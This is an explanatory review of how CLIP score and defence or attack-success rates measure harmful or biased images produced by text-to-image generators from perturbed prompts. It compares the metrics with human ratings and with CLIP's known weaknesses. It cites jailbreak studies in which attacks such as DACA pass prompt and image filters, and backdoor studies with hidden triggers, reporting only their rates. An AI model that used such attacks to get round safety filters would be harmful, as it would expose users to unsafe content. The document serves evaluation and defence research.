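# CLIP score and defence rate as measures of harmful or biased output from perturbed inputs

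## What the two metrics are and what they are taken to show

Researchers use CLIP score and defence rate to summarise how an image generator behaves when someone deliberately alters its input. CLIP score measures how well an image matches a piece of text, as computed by a pair of neural networks. Defence rate is the share of altered inputs that a safety measure stops or makes safe, usually as determined by an automatic classifier. Studies of attacks on image generators and defences against them routinely report both metrics, and readers often take a change in either one as evidence about harmful or biased pictures. How well a metric supports that reading depends on what it counts, which can differ between studies that use the same name for it.

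### Generators and perturbed inputs

A text-to-image generator first splits a written prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "cube", which splits into "cu" and "be". A neural network called the text encoder then maps the tokens to vectors, or lists of numbers, that carry the meaning of each word and some of its context. The image model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture, guided by those vectors. Because the noise differs from run to run, one prompt can produce many different pictures.

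*i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that early image generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 mostly used CLIP-style text encoders, later ones adopted the language model T5, and the most recent often use large language models or models that handle both text and images. Spingarn and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion 3 combines two CLIP encoders with T5, whereas FLUX.2 uses the language model Qwen3. The choice of encoder matters for measurement because CLIP is also used to compute the CLIP score. In an older generator, a misspelling that distorts the text encoder's output may distort the scoring network's output in much the same way, at least if the researcher scores the image against the misspelt prompt.

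A perturbed input is a prompt or image that someone has deliberately altered to change what the generator produces, often so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The alteration may be a few swapped characters, as in *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), a rewording, or, for generators that accept images as well as text, a faint change to an image's pixels. *MetaLogic* (2025) tests rewording by comparing images from pairs of prompts that have the same logical content but different grammar. It reports mismatched images for 54% of pairs that differ only in the order of their parts (such as "a cat and a dog" and "a dog and a cat") and for 86% of pairs with a more complex rearrangement. The common errors were missing, duplicated or misplaced objects and stray text, so a perturbation can change an output substantially without making it harmful.

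### CLIP and the CLIP score

OpenAI developed CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. Radford, Kim and colleagues describe it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, using 500,000 search queries and keeping up to 20,000 pairs for each. They then trained an image encoder and a text encoder together, each of which outputs a single vector.

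Each training batch held 32,768 image-text pairs, which allow about 1.07 billion combinations of one image with one text. Only 32,768 of these combinations are true pairs. Each training step adjusted both encoders to make the vectors of true pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. The training used no labels marking images as safe or unsafe, so whatever CLIP encodes about violence or nudity comes from the texts that accompanied such images.

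The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For a text vector c and an image vector v,

cos(c, v) = (c · v) / (‖c‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the vectors' matching entries multiplied together and summed, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. CLIP vectors have many more entries, with 512 in the ViT-B/32 version.

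Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this cosine into a published metric:

CLIP-S = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine in their data, and the values they saw generally ran from about 0 to about 0.4. Multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1, but scores can exceed 1, since a cosine of 0.44 gives a score of 1.1. Hessel and colleagues note that the rescaling applies only to ViT-B/32. The score for a set of images is the average over all image-text pairs.

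CLIP score was originally used to grade captions against a fixed image. Research on image generators uses the same formula to grade images against a fixed text, but the agreement with human ratings that Hessel and colleagues reported was for captions.

CLIP scores are reported on several scales, often without a clear label. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) notes that some works give rescaled values of around 0.75 and others raw cosines of around 0.3 for what amounts to the same result. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) reports the cosine times 100. Lightning AI's *CLIP Score* documentation gives the formula as max(100 × cos, 0), with a larger version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, as the default. Scores of 0.30, 30 and 0.75 may thus describe the same match. The scale matters even more for changes. A fall of 0.05 in the raw cosine covers an eighth of the range that Hessel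 and colleagues observed, whereas a fall of 0.05 in CLIP-S corresponds to only 0.02 in the raw cosine.

Multiplying by 100 also makes the score look like a percentage, which it is not. In an example from Lightning AI, an image of random pixels scores 24.4 against the text "a photo of a cat". *PATRONUS* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores between 15.1 and 15.7 for entirely black images against three sets of unsafe prompts. These figures may come from different versions of CLIP, so they do not establish a common zero point. But they suggest that the gap between a meaningless picture and a good match, which scores around 30, is fairly small, so a drop of a few points may be substantial.

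### The choice of reference text

A CLIP score compares an image with a text that the researcher chooses. The meaning of a high or low score depends on whether that text is the original prompt, the perturbed prompt, or a description of content the researcher suspects the image contains.

*Robustness in Both Domains* scores images against the original caption, so a low score indicates that the generator has drifted from what the user asked for. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) concerns backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a generator. It scores images from triggered prompts against the attacker's target prompt, so a high score means the attack has worked. It also scores images from clean prompts against the prompts themselves, and there a high score means the generator still functions normally.

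Li and colleagues, who propose a defence, treat a high CLIP score as desirable on benign prompts and a low score as desirable on unsafe ones. Their defended generator scores between 16 and 16.5 on unsafe prompts, close to the score for black images, and they interpret this as near-total refusal. This is reasonable for scores that low, because an image that scores like a black square probably contains little of anything. The interpretation is weaker for mid-range scores, because a violent picture unrelated to the prompt could score low, and a harmless picture that keeps the prompt's setting but leaves out its violence could score fairly high. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) avoids this problem by using CLIP score only for normal prompts, to check that a defence has not degraded ordinary use, and measuring safety with a separate "Risk Rate".

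Many experiments report a CLIP-score difference, which is the score of outputs from perturbed inputs minus the score of outputs from unperturbed inputs. This difference is informative only if both scores use the same reference text. If each image is scored against its own prompt, the difference reflects changes in the wording as well as changes in the image.

### Filters, judges and the four rates

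Attack and defence rates depend on a sequence of yes-or-no decisions, which *JailbreakDiffBench*, by Jin, Weng and colleagues, sets out formally. A prompt filter either blocks the prompt or passes it to the generator, which makes an image. An image filter then blocks that image or releases it to the user. Finally, a judge, either a classifier or a person, decides whether the image is harmful. The filters are part of the deployed system, while the judge is part of the evaluation. The paper's main experiments used the language model GPT-4o-mini as the prompt filter, a classifier called Multihead Detector as the image filter and the larger model GPT-4o as the judge, and people checked whether the images were harmful.

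Four rates follow from this chain:

- The flagged fraction is the share of outputs that the judge labels harmful.
- The bypass rate is the share of perturbed inputs that pass the filters, whether or not the resulting image is harmful.
- The attack success rate is the share of attack goals that count as achieved under a study's own rule. A typical rule requires that the input pass every filter and that the judge label the image harmful.
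- The defence rate is the share of perturbed inputs that count as stopped or made safe. It is often one minus the attack success rate.

Bypass rate and attack success rate can differ widely. Jin and colleagues report that, against Stable Diffusion 1.5, the DACA attack had a bypass rate of 57% and an attack success rate of 8.25%. That means 228 of the 400 prompts passed the filters and 33 produced an image that the judge classified as harmful. Another attack, SneakyPrompt, scored 7% on both measures, so DACA's bypass rate was about eight times as high while its attack success rate was only slightly higher.

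A metric's name does not reliably show which rate a paper reports. The "Unsafe Ratio" in *PromptSafe* (2025) is a flagged fraction. The "safety rate" in *InGuard* (2026) is a defence rate, the share of all test requests that the system either intercepts or answers with a safe image. Because the test requests include harmless ones, a generator with no protection would still score above zero. *InGuard* also reports a narrower rate that counts only unsafe images converted into safe ones and excludes interceptions.

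The reported rate also depends on whether images or prompts are counted. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) defines an unsafe rate for each, and counts a prompt as unsafe if any of its images is. Its standard test uses ten images for each of 4,703 prompts. If every image had an independent 10% chance of being labelled harmful, the rate per image would be 10% and the rate per prompt would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Li and colleagues likewise count an attack as successful if at least one of five images is unsafe according to four human evaluators.

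The criterion for success also differs. Jin and colleagues' formal definition requires the image to match the original prohibited prompt, but they describe the attack success rate they report only in terms of harmful content and passing the filters. One attack in *Tuning Just Enough* succeeds if the image shows a target artistic style, which need not be harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the meaning of the attack success rate varies between and within studies.

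CLIP score and flagged fraction also cannot be assumed to be independent measures. Jin and colleagues note that several common image classifiers, including Multihead Detector and Stable Diffusion's safety checker, use CLIP features. If the two numbers move together, it may be partly because they share a network.

### Validity, harm and bias

Chouldechova and colleagues define measurement validity as the extent to which an instrument measures what it is meant to measure. They distinguish it from reliability, which concerns random variation between samples. To show that a precise definition is not enough, they give the example of defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply that definition consistently, but it has nothing to do with safety. Similarly, the same version of CLIP always gives the same score for a given image and text, but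 this is not evidence that the score tracks harm.

Their framework also separates the criterion that researchers would ideally apply, such as an expert's ruling on whether an output breaks a stated policy, from the judge they actually use. Any errors the judge makes carry over into the fraction of outputs flagged. CLIP score differs from the ideal criterion in another way. A judge is at least meant to assess harm, whereas CLIP score measures how well an output matches a text, so it bears on harm only as far as that text does.

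Harm needs to be distinguished from bias, since many papers list the two together. A single image can show harm, such as a graphic injury. Bias, meaning a systematic skew in how a generator depicts groups of people, usually shows only across many images, though there are exceptions such as a demeaning caricature. For example, a skew becomes visible when a prompt that does not mention gender produces 95 male doctors in 100 pictures. Measuring such a skew requires counting over many outputs and comparing the result with a benchmark, which might be equal shares, the make-up of the actual profession, or the shares before the perturbation. The choice of benchmark is partly a value judgement.

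Neither metric provides such a count. A safety classifier labels each image separately, and an average CLIP score combines the scores of separate matches. CLIP may also add its own skew. Hessel and colleagues cite work by Agarwal and others in which CLIP made disproportionate errors about people, including misclassifying images of men into categories related to crime.

### A worked example with ten images

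The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher starts from one harmless prompt, "a doctor talking to a patient in a hospital corridor", and has ten perturbed versions of it, all intended to make the generator add graphic injury. The researcher records the filters' decisions without enforcing them, so the generator produces one image from each version. The researcher then computes two raw cosines for each image, one against the original prompt and one against the description "a bloody wound".

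| Image | Prompt filter | Image filter | Judge | Cosine, original prompt | Cosine, "a bloody wound" | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | harmful | 0.29 | 0.24 | man |
| 2 | pass | pass | harmful | 0.27 | 0.25 | man |
| 3 | pass | pass | harmless | 0.18 | 0.15 | man |
| 4 | pass | pass | harmless | 0.30 | 0.15 | woman |
| 5 | pass | pass | harmless | 0.17 | 0.14 | man |
| 6 | pass | pass | harmless | 0.31 | 0.17 | man |
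| 7 | pass | block | harmful | 0.26 | 0.27 | man |
| 8 | pass | block | harmless | 0.28 | 0.21 | man |
| 9 | block | not reached | harmful | 0.24 | 0.26 | woman |
| 10 | block | not reached | harmless | 0.20 | 0.16 | man |

The judge labels images 1, 2, 7 and 9 harmful, so the flagged fraction is 4/10, or 40%. Images 1 to 6 pass both filters, so the bypass rate is 60%. Only images 1 and 2 pass both filters and are harmful, so the attack success rate is 20%. The defence rate is one minus the attack success rate, or 80%.

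Other ways of calculating the defence rate are equally defensible. The filters blocked four of the ten inputs, or 40%. They stopped two of the four harmful images, or 50%. If the ten versions count as ten attempts at a single goal, the attack succeeded and the defence rate is zero. Without filters, the six harmless images would have given a safety rate of 60%, so the filters account for only 20 of the 80 percentage points.

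Against the original prompt, the ten cosines average 0.25. A paper might report this as 0.25, as 25 after multiplying by 100, or as 0.625 in CLIP-S. Suppose that images from the unperturbed prompt average 0.30. The CLIP-score difference is then −0.05 on the raw scale, −5 on the hundredfold scale and −0.125 in CLIP-S. Against "a bloody wound", the perturbed images average 0.20. If the unperturbed ones average 0.15, the difference is +0.05, so the sign of the difference depends on the reference text.

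The drop in CLIP score against the original prompt does not identify the harmful images. The four harmful images average 0.265 and the six harmless ones 0.24, because a bloodied patient in a hospital corridor still matches the prompt quite well. Images 3 and 5 score lowest, and they might be garbled scenes with nothing objectionable in them. Scoring the images against a description of the wound separates the two groups better here, averaging 0.255 for the harmful images and about 0.163 for the harmless ones, but the researcher had to know in advance what to look for.

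As for bias, eight of the ten doctors are men. A generator equally likely to produce men and women would give a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 11% of the time (112 of 1,024 equally likely sequences), so ten images are too few to establish a skew. A larger sample could establish one, but to attribute it to the perturbation, we would also need the same count for the unperturbed prompt. If that prompt also yields about eight men in ten, the perturbation has not changed the balance, even though the CLIP score has fallen.

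## Human ratings compared with CLIP score

CLIP score is a substitute for asking people how well an image matches a text, so it can be checked against human ratings. Researchers have found good agreement for captions of ordinary photographs. Agreement is weaker for generated images, where metrics that put questions to a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) usually match human ratings more closely. In nearly all of these studies, raters judged the match between image and text, not harm.

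### Captions of photographs

When Hessel and colleagues introduced CLIP score in 2021, they tested it on captions of photographs, some written by people and some by captioning programs. One test set, Flickr8K-Expert, has 5,664 image-caption pairs, each with three expert grades from 1 (unrelated caption) to 4 (no errors).

Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, measures agreement between a metric and the human raters. It is the share of pairs of items that the two order the same way minus the share they order differently, with a correction for ties, and the paper multiplies it by 100. CLIP score reached 51.2. SPICE, an older metric that compares a caption with captions people wrote for the same photograph, reached 44.9. Ignoring ties, these values mean that the metrics ordered about 76% and 72% of pairs as the raters did. On a second set, Composite, CLIP score reached 53.8 and SPICE 40.3. The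 best older metric, ViLBERTScore-F, came close on both sets (50.1 and 52.4), but unlike CLIP score, it needs human-written captions for comparison.

Correlations with human ratings depend on how the analyst treats the ratings. Hessel and colleagues counted each of the three expert grades separately. When they averaged the grades first, SPICE's correlation rose from 44.9 to 52.9, a larger change than the gap between SPICE and CLIP score. The ranking within their study is still fair because they treated every metric alike, but correlations from different studies are hard to compare.

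Tests with pairs of captions show more clearly where the metric works. In Pascal-50S, people chose between two captions, and Hessel and colleagues counted how often the preferred one had the higher CLIP score. For pairs written by people, this happened 99.3% of the time when one caption was wrong, but only 56.5% of the time when both were correct, compared with 50% by chance. The second figure is slightly unfair to CLIP score, because the annotators never saw the photograph and instead judged the two captions against another caption of it. No other metric in the comparison got above 65.4% on these pairs.

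Subtler errors fall in between. Using 32,000 photographs, Hessel and colleagues paired each correct caption with a copy in which one noun was wrong, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The correct caption scored higher 87.2% of the time. To check whether CLIP had just memorised pictures from the web, they also tested it on 250 private photographs never posted online. Of two captions for a photograph, the one most human judges chose scored higher in 86% of cases, while the judges agreed with one another in 93%.

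By analogy, a CLIP score should fall when a perturbation makes a generator draw the wrong thing entirely. It is much less likely to distinguish two pictures that both fit the prompt, even if one contains something objectionable.

Hessel and colleagues also reported where CLIP score did badly. On captions for news photographs, it matched human choices 65% of the time, whereas METEOR, a simple measure of word overlap with the published caption, matched them 93% of the time. News captions tend to name people, places and events that no one could confirm from the picture alone. On captions written in the voice of a personality, such as "dramatic" or "sympathetic", raters found the expressive caption more engaging than a plain one 65% of the time, but the plain one had the higher CLIP score 80% of the time. On clip art, CLIP score did better than chance but worse than the metrics that use human-written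 captions. The news result is relevant to harm because whether a picture is defamatory or demeaning can depend on who is in it and what the occasion was.

### Generated images

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025) compared 12 metrics with existing human scores for 2,400 generated images. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. The prompts fell into eight categories, including colour, shape, number and position.

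CLIP score's correlation with the human scores ranged from 0.223 for prompts that specify a number of objects to 0.535 for prompts about texture. CLIP score was not among the two best metrics in any category. It was furthest behind on colour, where its correlation was 0.282 and DA Score's was 0.772. DA Score is computed by asking a model whether each object has the right attribute. On complex prompts, the correlations were 0.276 for CLIP score and 0.638 for VQAScore, which is also based on questions.

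The question-based metrics did not always outperform CLIP score. For the arrangement of objects in two dimensions, CLIP score (0.369) did better than four of the five, and for texture it did better than one, TIFA (0.423). The images came from older generators, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, so the exact numbers may not hold for current ones. But Kasaei and colleagues were not promoting their own metric, which makes their comparison more trustworthy than most.

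CLIP scores clustered in the middle of the scale, so images of quite different quality received similar scores. Question-based scores were often close to the maximum of 1, which makes it hard to tell a good image from a very good one. A real change in quality may therefore produce only a small change in the average CLIP score, and may not change the average question-based score at all if the images already scored near the maximum.

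Some evidence supports the use of CLIP score on perturbed inputs. In *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), four annotators graded 200 images from adversarial prompts as not, partly or fully aligned with the original prompts. For 164 of the images, the grade corresponded to the CLIP score band (below 0.23, 0.23 to 0.26, or above 0.26).

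### Metrics that ask questions about the image

Question-based metrics come in two forms. VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model assigns to "yes" when asked whether an image depicts the whole prompt. TIFA and DSG break the prompt into small questions, such as "Is there a dog?" and "Is the dog brown?", and combine the answers. The separate answers also show which part of the prompt the generator missed, which CLIP score cannot show because it is a single cosine similarity.

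*DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) compares both forms with CLIP score on three sets of human ratings: GenAI-Bench (9,600 image-prompt pairs), TIFA160 (800 pairs) and part of RichHF (955 pairs). The table gives Spearman correlations with the ratings. Any model named in the table is the one that answered the questions.

| Metric | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 0.168 | 0.300 | 0.057 |
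| DSG, Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.437 | 0.610 | 0.489 |
| VQAScore, original 2024 model | 0.553 | 0.695 | 0.483 |
| VQAScore, Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.628 | 0.658 | 0.607 |
| DEPICT, Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.630 | 0.691 | 0.607 |
| DEPICT, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 |

The researchers developed DEPICT themselves and took the CLIP score figures from earlier publications instead of recomputing them. Neither fact explains the size of the gap, since VQAScore, which other researchers developed, also did far better than CLIP score on all three sets. CLIP score's RichHF figure of 0.057 deserves some caution, because a different coefficient, Pearson's correlation after fitting a curve to the scores, was 0.302. That is still the lowest value in the comparison, but it is not close to zero.

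Part of the advantage of question-based scores comes from the model that answers the questions. Replacing VQAScore's original model with a newer one raised its correlation with human ratings by 0.075 on GenAI-Bench and 0.124 on RichHF, but lowered it slightly on TIFA160. A study that reports a question-based score therefore needs to name the model, just as one that reports a CLIP score needs to name the CLIP version.

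The scoring rule can also fail badly on prompts that exclude something. Many metrics that split the prompt into questions treat "yes" as the right answer to every question. For the prompt "a street with no cars", the right answer to "Are there cars?" is "no", so a faithful image loses points. Ramos and colleagues tested this by having metrics pick the correct caption out of four for each of 5,914 photographs. Many of the captions mentioned something absent. A metric that counts only "yes" as correct picked the right caption 19.1% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, while VQAScore, whose single question includes the negation, did so 84.7% of the time.

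Their remedy is to put each question to the model twice, once with the image and once with only the prompt, and to reward agreement. If p is the probability of "yes" and q the probability of "no", the score for one question is

a = p(image) × p(prompt) + q(image) × q(prompt)

Suppose the question is "Are there cars?" Based on the prompt, the probability is 0.05 for "yes" and 0.95 for "no". Based on an image of an empty street, it is 0.10 for "yes" and 0.90 for "no". The fixed rule scores the image at 0.10, while the agreement rule scores it at 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.86. The agreement rule alone raised accuracy on the caption test from 19.1% to 88.3%. The full DEPICT metric also gives more weight to questions that the prompt answers clearly, then averages the result with a VQAScore-style score for the whole prompt.

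Negation matters in safety research because a reference text may well specify that an image contains no blood or no nudity. Replacing CLIP score with a question-based metric could introduce a new error on such texts unless the metric handles "no" correctly.

### Figurative language, knowledge and culture

The studies so far mostly cover objects and attributes that the prompt names explicitly. CLIP score agrees even less with human ratings when a good image depends on something else.

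A simile prompt names an object that should not appear in the image. A picture of "a runner as fast as a cheetah" should normally show a runner and no cheetah. *Simile Understanding in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compared metrics with human ratings of 500 prompt-image pairs. CLIP score had a correlation of 0.382 with a human rating that tracked whether the literal object was visible, but almost no correlation (−0.043) with how relevant people found the image to the prompt. The two human ratings were strongly negatively correlated (−0.601), so people tended to find images that showed the literal object less relevant. CLIP score therefore partly tracked whether a named object was present, even when it should have been absent.

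A metric designed for this problem can do much better. In *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), a vision-language model answered four specific questions about unwanted literal objects, and 12 people answered the same questions about 30 images. The model's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.939 with the people's average. The image set was small, and averaging over 12 people removes most individual disagreement, so a general-purpose metric can't be expected to match this correlation on ordinary ratings. Still, the result suggests that automatic scores can follow human judgement closely when the model and the people answer the same narrow questions.

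Factual correctness is harder to judge from the prompt's wording alone. *KnowVis* (2026) asked people whether generated images showed world knowledge correctly. CLIP score's correlation with their judgements was at most 0.22 in any of three broad fields, and negative in formal science. Questions written to test the relevant knowledge matched these judgements better than CLIP score or VQAScore did.

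Cultural content raises a similar difficulty. For *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) collected 10,911 ratings of 3,637 images from people in ten countries. One prompt asked for a couple exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding, and raters could mark an image down for lacking a sacred fire or a priest, which the prompt implies but does not mention. When raters found an image less than fully aligned, they cited problems with implied elements in about half of the cases. A CLIP score computed against the prompt compares the image with text that does not mention those elements.

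CLIP score was consistently weak at matching human alignment ratings in tests by Nayak and colleagues. The two metrics that came closest both use vision-language models, but their correlations with the ratings were only 0.31 and 0.30. The raters' own judgements correlated at only 0.38 with one another, so some of the shortfall reflects real disagreement about what a culturally faithful picture looks like. Using a vision-language model was not enough by itself, since the model underlying the best metric reached only 0.17 before its developers trained it on human judgements of images.

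*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested image-editing models by instructing them five times in a row to make a picture represent a subject in a given country. Seventeen experts rated images depicting their own countries for image quality and cultural representation, and the average of these two ratings gave a human quality score. Over the five edits, this score fell by 44.2% on average, while CLIP score rose by 0.7%. The correlation between the two scores across images was 0.42.

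The results behind the averages varied by editor. With Qwen-Image-Edit, CLIP score rose in all six countries while human ratings fell by between 19% and 66%. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, ratings barely changed, and CLIP score fell slightly in five of the six. With NextStep-1, both fell in most countries. A researcher choosing an editor by the change in CLIP score would have picked Qwen-Image-Edit over Stable Diffusion 3.5, contrary to the experts' ratings.

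The study has two limitations. First, the human score did not include a rating of how well the image matched the prompt, so CLIP score may have measured the match correctly while the pictures became uglier or less authentic. Aesthetic Score, a general measure of visual appeal, correlated with the human score at 0.78, which fits that explanation. Second, the reported CLIP scores are inconsistent. They are around 1.9 to 2.1 in one analysis and above 3 in another, which also shows a larger rise. The direction is the same in both analyses, however, and the study is a clear case of CLIP score staying steady during a decline that people could easily see.

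### Why agreement on alignment is not agreement on harm

In the ten-image example above, pictures of a bloodied patient still matched the harmless hospital prompt well. Raters could agree perfectly with CLIP score about how closely such pictures match the prompt without judging whether the pictures are harmful.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *MJ-Bench*, tested judgements of alignment and safety separately. Each test item combined an instruction with two images, one of which human experts had confirmed as better. The better image followed the instruction more accurately in the alignment items and was less harmful in the safety items. The researchers made some of the safety items by removing the most toxic words from a prompt and generating a second image from the edited version. They made others by covering the explicit parts of a sexually explicit picture.

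Excluding near-ties, the better image had the higher CLIP score in 59.5% of the alignment items but only 33.3% of the safety items, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the safety items, the more harmful image therefore scored higher about twice as often as the safer one. This would be expected if the instruction described the harmful content, because an image with that content removed matches the instruction less well. CLIP score may be measuring that match correctly in such cases, but a high score does not show that the image is safe.

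Human ratings of bias also did not follow ratings of alignment. Nayak and colleagues asked raters to flag stereotypes as well as grade how well images matched their prompts. Of the four generators tested, Flux had the lowest alignment (0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1) and the smallest share of images flagged as stereotypical. Stable Diffusion 3.5 had slightly better alignment (0.66) and the largest share. The two closed-source generators had the best alignment overall, but raters in six of the ten countries found them more stereotypical. Raters saw only one image per generator for each prompt, so they could flag a stereotyped image but not a skew that shows up over many images.

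There is also a statistical reason not to carry a correlation over from one judgement to another. Let r be the correlation between CLIP score and human alignment ratings, and s the correlation between alignment ratings and harm ratings for the same images. The correlation between CLIP score and harm can then lie anywhere between

rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)) and rs + √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

If r and s are both 0.5, which would be fairly strong compared with the results of the studies above, the range runs from −0.5 to 1, so CLIP score could rise with harm, fall with it or have no relation to it. To narrow the range, people would have to rate harm directly on the same images that receive a CLIP score. Nayak and colleagues had stereotype flags for every image, but they compared the metrics only with ratings of alignment, image quality and overall impression.

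## Controlled tests of what changes a CLIP score

Controlled tests show which features of an image or text affect CLIP score by changing one feature, such as word order or the gender of the person shown, and holding the rest fixed. Correlations with human ratings only show how closely the score follows people's judgements. The tests show that some changes in meaning hardly affect the score, while some changes irrelevant to how well the text matches the image affect it substantially.

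### What CLIP's training rewards

CLIP was trained to match each image to its caption among all the captions in a batch. Suppose a caption reads "a black dog chasing a white cat". If no other picture in the batch shows a dog and a cat, those two nouns identify the right image, and encoding which animal is chasing or which one is white does little to improve the match. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) describes this as a weakness of the training objective, because a model can match an image to its caption using only the image's salient features and ignore other words, even when they occur in the training data.

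Captions also omit details. People tend to give exact counts for small groups and write "several" or "a group of" for larger ones, and *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* found that models count small numbers better. The models did worse with "left" and "right" than with "on" and "under".

CLIP reduces each image and each text to a single vector. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a sentence's structure these vectors preserve, using the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP and photographs labelled with the objects they contain. For texts of the form "A and B", the score followed the average of the separate scores for A and B (a rank correlation of 0.82) more closely than the lower of the two (0.74). If the score reflected the meaning of "and", it would follow the lower one, because an image that lacks either object doesn't fit the description. Images containing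 both objects had the highest average score for only 60% of the object pairs.

Replacing "and" with "or" barely changed the ranking of images. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.94, compared with 0.95 for a trivial rewording. The score thus depended mainly on which things the text mentioned and very little on how it combined them.

### Word order, roles and counts

Researchers have tested for this weakness since at least 2022, when Winoground appeared. Each Winoground item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, so only word order determines which caption belongs to which image. According to *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025), CLIP-style models do only slightly better than chance on it. ARO, from 2023, tests attributes, relations and word order separately. In some tests of this kind, the wrong captions differed in style from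 the right ones, so a model could often spot them without looking at the image. SugarCrepe, also from 2023, addressed this by using a language model to write fluent wrong captions.

Special training improves the results. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports gains over CLIP of 21.9% on ARO's word-order test, 14.4% on its relation test and 5.8% on its attribute test. Some earlier gains were overstated because the benchmarks did not test whether a model still accepted a caption reworded without a change of meaning. These gains do not help a study that computes its scores with ordinary CLIP.

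Newer encoders still have the problem. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, tested seven models, including SigLIP 2, Perception Encoder and the much larger Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B. They wrote captions for 5,000 photographs, with known numbers of objects, attributes and relations. They then checked whether each model scored the correct caption above four copies that each had one detail wrong, such as "a white sofa" in place of "a dark brown sofa".

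Each additional attribute in a caption lowered accuracy on attributes by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points, across all models and caption types. In captions that combined all three kinds of detail, each additional object lowered accuracy on objects by 1.8 to 3.6 points, and each additional relation lowered accuracy on relations by 1.7 to 7.1 points. Adding details of a different kind usually didn't lower accuracy and often raised it. At 4.1 points per attribute, going from two attributes to six would lower accuracy on attributes by about 16 points.

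Gandhi and colleagues also tested whether models had trouble combining details. They split each caption into single-fact statements and counted a success only if the model got every statement right. For captions with all three kinds of detail, this raised accuracy by only 0.8 points for OpenCLIP and 5.3 for the Qwen3 model. For captions with only objects and attributes, the gain was 12.7 points for SigLIP 2. Combining details is part of the problem, but models also miss individual details. Because the captions were synthetic, the exact slopes may not hold for prompts written by people.

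These studies count how often the right caption scores higher, not how far the score moves. *SVG-Score* (Cipriano, Zini and colleagues, 2026) measured how far it moves on 200 vector graphics (drawings made of geometric shapes). The researchers kept each drawing fixed and changed one kind of detail in its caption. Changing the quantities, or replacing spatial terms with their opposites, left CLIP scores almost unchanged. Changing the colours had a slightly larger effect. Scores dropped sharply when the researchers instead kept the caption and replaced the drawing with plain coloured circles or a blank background. Vector graphics look unlike most of CLIP's training images, which may exaggerate CLIP's insensitivity to caption details, but the pattern fits the results for photographs.

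In a perturbation study, a steady CLIP score can be misread as evidence that the output has not changed in any important way. A picture of a police officer shielding a child and one of an officer threatening a child contain the same people and perhaps the same street. If a perturbation turns one into the other, the score against the original prompt may barely fall. The risk of misreading the score is greatest with long prompts, where the altered detail is one among many.

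The opposite mistake is also possible. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) argues that CLIP tends to give simple, literal images higher scores than richly detailed ones for the same prompt. Its explanation treats the score as roughly

I(v;t) / √(I(t) × (I(v;t) + I(v|t)))

where I(t) is the information in the text, I(v;t) is the information that image and text share, and I(v|t) is whatever else the image contains. If the text holds 4 units and the image shares them all, an image with nothing else scores 4/√(4 × 4), or 1. An image with 5 further units of detail scores 4/√(4 × 9), or about 0.67. This is an analogy, since CLIP does not compute these quantities, but it shows how a perturbation that only adds background detail could lower the score while everything the user asked for is still there.

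### Negation

Adding "no" to a text usually moves the score in the wrong direction. Alshehri and colleagues compared the texts "a X" and "no X" for many kinds of object. For "a X", an image with the object outscored an image without it 88% of the time, so CLIP detected the objects well. For "no X", the image without the object should score higher, but it did so only 11.2% of the time. For five versions of CLIP that other researchers had retrained to handle composition or negation, the figure was between 9.3% and 19.0%. For "neither A nor B", images with neither object did not have the highest average score for any pair of objects.

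The word "no" does affect the text vector. Alshehri and colleagues split each text vector into a part that the vectors for the named objects could account for and a remainder. Amplifying the remainder raised accuracy on "no X" from 12% to about 66%, so the remainder held usable information that had too little effect on the ordinary score. For "neither A nor B", the remainder itself pointed in the wrong direction, and amplifying it did not help.

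A simpler remedy worked better, giving the right order 88.7% of the time. It scored the object by itself, converted the score to a probability that the object was present, and subtracted that probability from one.

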